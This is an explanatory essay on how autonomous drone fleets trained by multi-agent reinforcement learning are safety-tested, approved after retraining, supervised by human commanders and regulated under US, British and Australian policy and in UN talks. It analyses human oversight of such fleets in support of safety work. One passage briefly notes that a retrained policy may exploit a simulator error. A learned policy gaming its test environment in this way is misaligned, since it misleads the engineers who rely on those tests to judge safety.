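| Every aircraft flies the tested version | A check of the software before each take-off | An update that reaches only some aircraft |

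The claim about the simulator is the weakest of the six. Few real flights will take place in strong gusts or with broken radios, so most of the evidence about faults has to come from simulation. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure of each claim. If their doubts were independent, they could be about 74% sure that all six hold. But the doubts are not independent, because an error in the simulator would also undermine the claims about single and shared faults. Extra simulated runs would not reveal that error. In the cloakroom, even the detailed simulation understated how long real robots spent in the forbidden zone. The search team should therefore use its limited flying time to test the conditions where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, even if that leaves fewer routine flights to report.

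A fleet that never takes off would satisfy every claim in the table. If people are aboard the missing boat, a failed search is a safety problem, so the safety case also needs a claim about how often the fleet finds the boat in time.

### The American rules

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets Department of Defense policy for weapons with autonomous functions. According to an official department account, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it qualifies for a specific exemption. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so a search fleet would need approval under ordinary acquisition and safety rules.

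For armed fleets, the directive calls for realistic testing that includes analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. It does not specify a number of test runs, a method for testing groups or what counts as the system. Five individually approved aircraft might therefore form a fleet whose joint behaviour nobody has reviewed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues for treating the connected chain of sensors, software and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. A review on that basis would be more likely to cover interactions between vehicles.

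If machine learning changes how a system operates, the directive requires the system to be tested again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. A new senior review is necessary only when there are substantial changes to, for example, the algorithms, missions or operating environment. Retraining a joint policy clearly calls for new tests, but officials have to judge whether it also calls for a new review.

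Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 text added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, without major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the text an inadequate response to the risks. Outsiders can hardly judge how the process works in practice, because officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

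The rules were under revision in 2026. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. News coverage up to early December mentions no new version, so the 2023 text was probably still in force. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and requires contracts to stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. A company that discovered a dangerous fault in a fleet's policy might therefore need federal approval before switching it off.

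The Pentagon's operational test office also issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems in December 2024, and its research and engineering office followed with a guidebook on tests during development in February 2025. Under both, testing continues after a system enters service, because new data and software can change what it does. Applying the guidance requires staff, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff by about half.

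A Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that people must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and that teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Such a record would support the claim that every aircraft flies the tested version. But the instruction mainly concerns AI that helps programmers write code. Retraining may alter millions of numbers in a network without changing any code, which leaves a reviewer no changed lines to read.

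### Britain's policy and an Australian proposal

Britain's Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936 in November 2024. The policy covers the ministry's AI in general, including unarmed systems, and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. It applies throughout a system's life, so its duties continue when engineers retrain a model in service. It deals with responsibility and risk, and does not prescribe a particular test for groups of agents trained together. Detailed evidence would come from the safety case, which British defence contractors normally have to supply under Defence Standard 00-56.

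The Australian Army has published a proposal that deals directly with groups. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, is not a rule and binds nobody. It uses the example of the Army's "hyper-teaming" project, which combines people with air and ground robots for surveillance. The article asks planners to address five matters:

- *Agency*: whether the swarm acts as one agent or as several independent ones.
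- *Goals*: what each member and the whole group must achieve, by when, and how someone will measure it.
- *Information*: which information is safety-critical, and how to check it in time.
- *Communication*: who needs to exchange what.
- *Interdependencies*: where one member's failure would stop or mislead others.

The last item, a map of interdependencies, would be especially useful in a fleet's safety case because it could show, for example, that three aircraft rely on a fourth to relay their messages. The article also points out that checking information takes time, and that even a few minutes' delay can disrupt an operation.

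Its advice on goals is less complete, because it suggests that planners need to monitor only one global goal for a swarm acting as one agent. Five aircraft could meet the goal of finding the boat while one strayed into an airliner's path, so planners would also need to set limits for each aircraft. It also leaves out steps for retraining or software updates, although an update can change the interdependencies that planners have mapped.

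| Document | Status | On groups | On retraining and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy for weapons; update ordered in June 2026 | Testing must look for unexpected emergent behaviour | New tests; new senior review if changes are substantial |
| US test guidance | Manual and guidebook for AI-enabled systems | General methods that testers must adapt to a fleet | Testing continues in service |
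| Britain's JSP 936 | Binding policy for defence AI | No prescribed test for joint learning | Duties continue through the system's life |
| Australian article | Proposal | Maps roles, goals and interdependencies | No steps |

### Approval after retraining

None of these documents gives a procedure for a fleet that flies, retrains on that day's data and flies again the next day. A safety case can reduce the work of reassessment by separating claims that depend on the learned policy from those that do not.

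In the search fleet's case, the separation claim still holds after retraining if the filter's proof covers any action the policy might propose, and if the filter, sensors and aircraft have not changed. The claims about faults need new test runs, because the aircraft may now react differently to a lost partner. The engineers must also recheck the simulator, because the new policy may fly in situations where nobody has compared the simulator with reality, or exploit a simulator error that the old policy did not.

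A fleet retrained every day could be tested overnight in tens of thousands of simulated runs but few real ones. Three real test flights without a failure would, on their own, show only that the failure rate is probably below 63%. Daily retraining would therefore have to rely on simulation and on limits that do not depend on the policy.

Updates that don't change the policy can matter just as much. For example, a new radio driver that delays messages by a tenth of a second might violate the assumptions behind the filter's proof. The simplest way to avoid mixing old and new versions in flight is to keep the whole fleet on one approved version, with the previous version ready to restore.

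A defence ministry could approve changes to a fleet in advance, as American medical regulators do for AI-based devices. The manufacturer submits a plan that states which changes it intends to make and which tests each must pass, and changes within the approved plan do not need a new application. For a fleet, the plan might allow retraining on new weather data but not on new types of mission. The effects of a permitted change would be harder to predict with joint policies, since a small change in layout led the hide-and-seek agents to a different strategy. The plan would therefore need to limit the fleet's behaviour as well as the training data.

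### Faster fielding and stricter tests

The argument for faster approval is that waiting also has risks. If a fleet's policy fails under a new kind of jamming, the fleet will keep failing while a corrected version waits for approval. NSPM-11 aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.

A Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 applies this reasoning to counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that officials will give interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. The armed services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates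 Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, limits that ban to the "same system, configuration and use case". The rule is reasonable for an unchanged product, but if officials extended it to trained fleets, they would have to decide, before anyone had tested the effects of retraining, whether it counts as a material change.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, put the opposing case to Hegseth in a June letter, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revised directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned of friendly fire and civilian harm. He objects to losing safeguards, but not to every update of the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't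 Need an Overhaul* likewise describes the revision as a welcome chance to tighten the directive's definitions.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why both sides have a point. Suppose the current policy fails in 10% of missions under new jamming, and an update reduces this to 4%. The update also has a 2% chance of containing a hidden fault that makes every aircraft fail. Its expected failure rate is

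$$0.98 \times 4\% + 0.02 \times 100\% = 5.9\%.$$

The fleet does better on average with the untested update, but there is a 1-in-50 chance that the whole fleet fails at once. A commander could reasonably accept that risk for unarmed aircraft over open sea, where failure might mean losing a night's search and some expensive aircraft. For armed aircraft near people, the average leaves out the most important part of the risk, which is the chance that they all fail at once.

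The Pentagon is also changing who does the testing. A memorandum of 30 September created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare and try out a purchasing process based on rapid testing and fielding. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that further guidance with near-term deadlines followed two months after Hegseth proposed the command. Putting testers and operators in one organisation should shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but it also gives the people who judge the evidence a reason to want a quick approval. Independent verification in AMLAS-RL is meant to avoid this conflict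 of interest.

Shortened testing is easiest to justify when an update corrects a known fault, an unchanged filter still limits what the aircraft can do, and operators can restore the old version. It is hardest to justify for a newly retrained joint policy for an armed fleet, because any new fault would be present in every aircraft and earlier flights would have tested a different policy.

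## Human command of a fleet and the international debate

Once a fleet has approval, its commander has to give most orders to the whole group, because no one can steer 20 aircraft at the same time. The commander can set a goal, an area, a time limit and the permitted actions, and can order the fleet to stop or return. An order to the search fleet might be "look for the boat in these 100 squares until 16:00, stay above 50 metres, and return if I recall you".

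Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish three things that are often called human control. *Command* is the orders that people give, *control* is how software distributes the resulting tasks within the swarm, and *coordination* is how the vehicles carry out those tasks together. During a mission, people usually take part only in command. Engineers settle most of the rest beforehand, through design or training.

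A learned policy can follow only the kinds of instruction it received as inputs in training. If the search aircraft never trained with the order "start in the south", sending it to them in flight would do nothing useful. Limits on area and time don't depend on the policy, because a filter can keep the aircraft inside the area and a clock can send them home at 16:00. The commander can therefore rely most on orders about where and how long the aircraft fly, and least on orders about how they do the job.

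Unlike a recall order, a time limit also works without a radio link. Engineers have to decide in advance whether an aircraft that loses its link carries on, circles or returns. They also have to define what "stop" means for vehicles that cannot hover.

### Four ways to organise a fleet

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a network of European disarmament institutes, describes four command structures. Two have a central planner and two do not. For the search fleet they would work roughly like this:

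| Structure | Who assigns tasks | What the operator can see | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | One controller commands every aircraft | The whole plan | Any aircraft's task |
| Hierarchy | Leaders pass tasks down through layers | Each subgroup's task | A subgroup's task, or its leader |
| Agreement | The aircraft vote or bid | The bids and the result, if the aircraft report them | The priorities that decide the bidding |
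| Local interaction | No one; each aircraft responds to its neighbours | Positions, and the pattern they form | Settings that all the aircraft share, such as spacing |

According to Verbruggen, the behaviour of centralised swarms is easier to plan in advance, but these swarms distribute orders slowly and depend on their leader. Decentralised swarms keep working with poor radio links and have no single point of failure, but each vehicle decides using local information, and the group is harder to predict. Armed forces expect jamming, so they have a strong reason to prefer decentralised swarms, which give an operator the least information to monitor.

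A fleet trained centrally and then run on separate policies is closest to the last row of the table. The operator's screen can show where the five aircraft are, but it can't show their plan because they don't have one. Engineers can move such a fleet up the table by adding a commander policy that gives readable orders, as the Swiss air-combat researchers did in simulation.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call direct control of individual robots in a swarm both impossible and counterproductive. In a fleet of five it is possible, since an operator could take over one aircraft. But in a trained fleet it would probably be counterproductive, because the other four have learned to fly with aircraft running the same learned policy, not with one flown by hand.

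### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Robotics researchers often start with a simple estimate called *fan-out*. If a vehicle can be left alone for a time $T_N$ and then needs attention for a time $T_I$, one person can look after

$$N = \frac{T_N}{T_I} + 1$$

vehicles. An aircraft that needs 10 seconds of attention after every 50 seconds alone gives $N = 6$. But six such aircraft would keep the operator busy all the time, with nothing left for a surprise.

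People's performance drops before that point. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that mostly flew themselves, alongside other tasks. With 16, the participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and were less aware of the situation. The researchers suggest that performance drops noticeably once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time, which would reduce the six aircraft to four. Wang and colleagues (2009) had participants direct the paths and cameras of 4, 8 or 12 robots in a simulated search for disaster victims. Results improved from 4 to 8 robots and worsened from 8 to 12.

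Participants in both experiments had to attend to vehicles individually. One person can command many more vehicles by giving orders to whole groups. In DARPA's OFFSET programme, one operator commanded 160 real and simulated vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) estimated the workload of one team's swarm commander in OFFSET's final field exercise. The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. This doesn't show that an ordinary soldier could do the same, or that anyone would notice if one of a hundred vehicles started to go wrong.

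Verbruggen notes that the light workload of supervising several systems from a distance reduces fatigue but increases boredom and loss of attention. She considers the switch to closer control in an emergency especially difficult, because the operator must first work out what state the system is in.

### Predicting and correcting a swarm

More human involvement doesn't always improve the result. Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) let people guide 50 to 200 simulated robots in a foraging task, either by selecting groups and giving them orders or by placing beacons that influenced any robots nearby. The robots did better with no operator in open surroundings, but operators who selected groups did best in complicated ones. A plausible explanation is that people helped the robots where they could see something about the layout that the robots could not, and otherwise mostly interrupted them.

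The timing of an order also matters. In an experiment by Nagavalli and colleagues (2015), participants had to redirect a simulated swarm to a second shape while it was still forming the first. From some arrangements, the swarm reached the second shape sooner if the participant let it settle before sending the order. The researchers call this effect *neglect benevolence*. Participants learned to give the order close to the best moment, and did better when a display showed the quantities on which the robots were converging.

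So people can learn how a swarm responds. But this swarm followed a known rule, so the researchers could calculate the best moment and choose what to display. Both would be harder with a trained neural network, and retraining might suddenly make the operator's experience out of date. None of these experiments used a fleet trained by MARL. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that there was a "dearth of studies" on how people can command swarms effectively, and this still seems true for learned fleets.

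### Twenty seconds with a search fleet

Suppose the five aircraft fly in a line at 20 metres per second, and each responds to its neighbours once a second. A patch of glare that looks like a boat draws the first aircraft off course. Each of the others follows one second after the aircraft ahead of it, so the whole fleet has changed direction after 4 seconds.

Assume that the operator needs 6 seconds to notice the change on a map, 10 to understand it and 3 to choose and send an order, and that the order takes 1 second to arrive and take effect:

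$$6 + 10 + 3 + 1 = 20 \text{ seconds}, \qquad 20 \times 20 = 400 \text{ metres}.$$

By then, the first aircraft has flown 400 metres in the wrong direction and the fleet has been in its new pattern for 16 seconds. An alarm that cut the noticing time to 1 second would still leave a delay of 15 seconds, in which the aircraft would fly 300 metres, because the operator would spend most of that time understanding what had happened.

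These times are invented but plausible. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. An aircraft in the search fleet would fly between 38 and 514 metres in that time. The drivers had only one familiar vehicle to understand, so a person watching five aircraft would probably not be quicker.

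Whether 20 seconds is fast enough depends on the danger. If the nearest closed airspace is 5 kilometres away, the fleet needs over four minutes to reach it, so the operator has plenty of time. If two aircraft are 50 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second, they will collide in 5 seconds unless a filter on board prevents it. If the fleet changes its pattern every 10 seconds, each order arrives two patterns too late. Corrections based on such old information could make matters worse, as they did for the aircraft that steered by stale measurements.

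Designers can give the operator more time by having the fleet wait for confirmation before certain actions. This slows the fleet down, and it helps only if the operator considers each request. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake, killing three people, although trained crews were supervising the batteries. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the British aircraft had about a minute to decide.

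### Whether such control is enough

The debate usually centres on the phrase *meaningful human control*, which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Verbruggen observes that even supporters of the concept disagree on what it consists of and how to use it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed three elements: people make an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the weapon has been realistically tested with properly trained operators. A weapon could satisfy all three even if its operator could not steer or recall it after launch.

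Some in the debate think tested limits and prior approval are sufficient. Navies have used homing torpedoes since the Second World War, and a captain who fires one relies on tests rather than the ability to call it back. The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that the law of war does not require any particular degree of control over a weapon, and that the aim should be for machines to carry out their commanders' intentions. In line with this, its Directive 3000.09 uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

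Human command of an autonomous system depends heavily on who sets its limits. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. Commanders of the naval Aegis system write a doctrine for each mission that restricts how the system may act in specific situations, and someone has to insert a physical key before it can fire. Patriot operators choose from pre-programmed modes on a display. Some analysts therefore say that Aegis reflects the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects the intent of its designers and testers. A trained fleet resembles Patriot in this respect, unless the commander can set limits that a filter enforces.

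The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, has argued since 2021 that states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, after the UN talks in November 2026, the ICRC contrasted such weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable path. The comparison is somewhat selective, since a homing torpedo's path is not known in advance either. However, a torpedo does not have to react to 19 others that are reacting to it, as a vehicle in a fleet of 20 may.

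The ICRC, however, is concerned with a fleet's effects. If a fleet operates for ten minutes in a small stretch of sea without civilians, its effects might be quite predictable even though nobody could forecast each vehicle's route. The ICRC itself recommends limits on area, duration and types of target. The two sides therefore agree on more than their headline positions suggest. They disagree about weapons that such limits cannot make predictable enough, and about whether an international rule should forbid them or each state should decide for itself.

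Ekelhof and Persi Paoli take an intermediate position. They argue that coordination among vehicles does not inevitably remove human control, and point to the many ways command and coordination can be designed. This shows that control is possible in principle, but they also note a lack of studies, which is a reason not to assume that a particular fleet is under human control.

Verbruggen is more doubtful, especially about decentralised swarms of cheap vehicles with weak sensors. Her paper can be criticised for relying on laboratory work and for predicting that operational military swarms were a few decades away. Ukrainian units were reportedly using small coordinated groups of drones six years later. If that report is right, she overestimated how long development would take, but the faster pace strengthens her advice to settle questions of control early, before money and reputations are committed.

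### Distinction, proportionality and responsibility

Under the law of armed conflict, the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that these duties already apply to autonomous weapons. People are responsible for meeting them, but the user of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where.

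*Distinction* suffers most directly from distribution shift. A network that can tell warships from fishing boats in the waters where it was trained may fail to do so elsewhere. Agreement among vehicles that run the same network provides little extra confirmation, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

*Proportionality* compares the civilian harm that an attacker expects with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Because the rule is based on expectation, it tolerates some uncertainty, but a clean test record supports a commander's expectation only in conditions like those of the tests. Five vehicles might also each take an action that is acceptable by itself while the harm from all five is excessive, and a check on each vehicle separately would miss this. Altmann and colleagues found the same gap between members and group in their grid worlds.

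Precautions also depend on timing. Attackers have to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If the operator needs 20 seconds to respond and the fleet acts in 4, either the fleet must be able to detect such a change itself or the commander must restrict it to situations where a change is unlikely.

Responsibility is easier to settle for states than for individuals. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody intended the outcome. Individual criminal guilt normally requires intent or knowledge. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but this does not extend to machines, which cannot commit crimes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for some actions of a sufficiently autonomous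 weapon, because neither the programmer nor the commander chose them and punishing the machine makes no sense.

The lawyer Michael Schmitt replied a few years later that people still decide to field the weapon and remain responsible for that decision. This argument is convincing for a commander who sends out a fleet knowing that it cannot tell civilians from combatants. It is less convincing for one who relied in good faith on an official approval, if the vehicles then did together what none had done in testing. That case may involve no crime, as with many accidents involving ordinary weapons. The victims would then depend on the state for compensation, and the state would need records showing whether the cause was the reward, the simulator, an update or an order. The public explanation for the collision between two US Navy drone boats cited both software and human error.

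### The UN negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its decisions require consensus, so one state can block them. An expert group spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that in September 2025 states disputed even the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and that 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the draft.

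The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply. The organisation, which campaigns for a treaty, also says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

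The text addresses groups, at least by implication. Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "combination" of at least one weapon with other technology, "operating together", which can identify, select and engage a target and cause death without a human operator intervening. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination". The group's chair said the change made no real difference. Aurel Sari disputes this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He argues that in a network where different sensors and weapons join in from one moment to the next, it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the system.

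The wider wording has an advantage for fleets because it could treat an unarmed aircraft that finds targets for four armed ones as part of the system, so a legal review would have to consider all five aircraft together. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must carry out such a review for any new weapon. But the wording might also cover equipment that only occasionally supplies data, and Sari doubts whether the negotiators intended that. The wording does not cover an unarmed search fleet.

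In comments on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) called paragraph 25 essential and asked states not to weaken it. In a summary of the same proposals, the ICRC (2026) also called for two rules in any binding agreement. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would allow autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as warships, and not against a house that becomes a target because soldiers are using it. This would remove the need for software to make many of the judgements that depend most on context.

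The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the group can recommend the instrument's legal form and that a binding protocol remains possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

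Learning after deployment has received much less attention. Human Rights Watch's account of the September text mentions no rule about it. The deleted references would have come closest, because retraining puts a policy's predictability and traceability in doubt, and most decisions about a learned fleet's behaviour are made during design and development. Additional Protocol I requires a review of a "new" weapon but does not settle whether a fleet that retrained overnight is one. If the eventual instrument covers only the use of weapons, the choice of reward, simulator and training partners will still be left to each state's own reviews.
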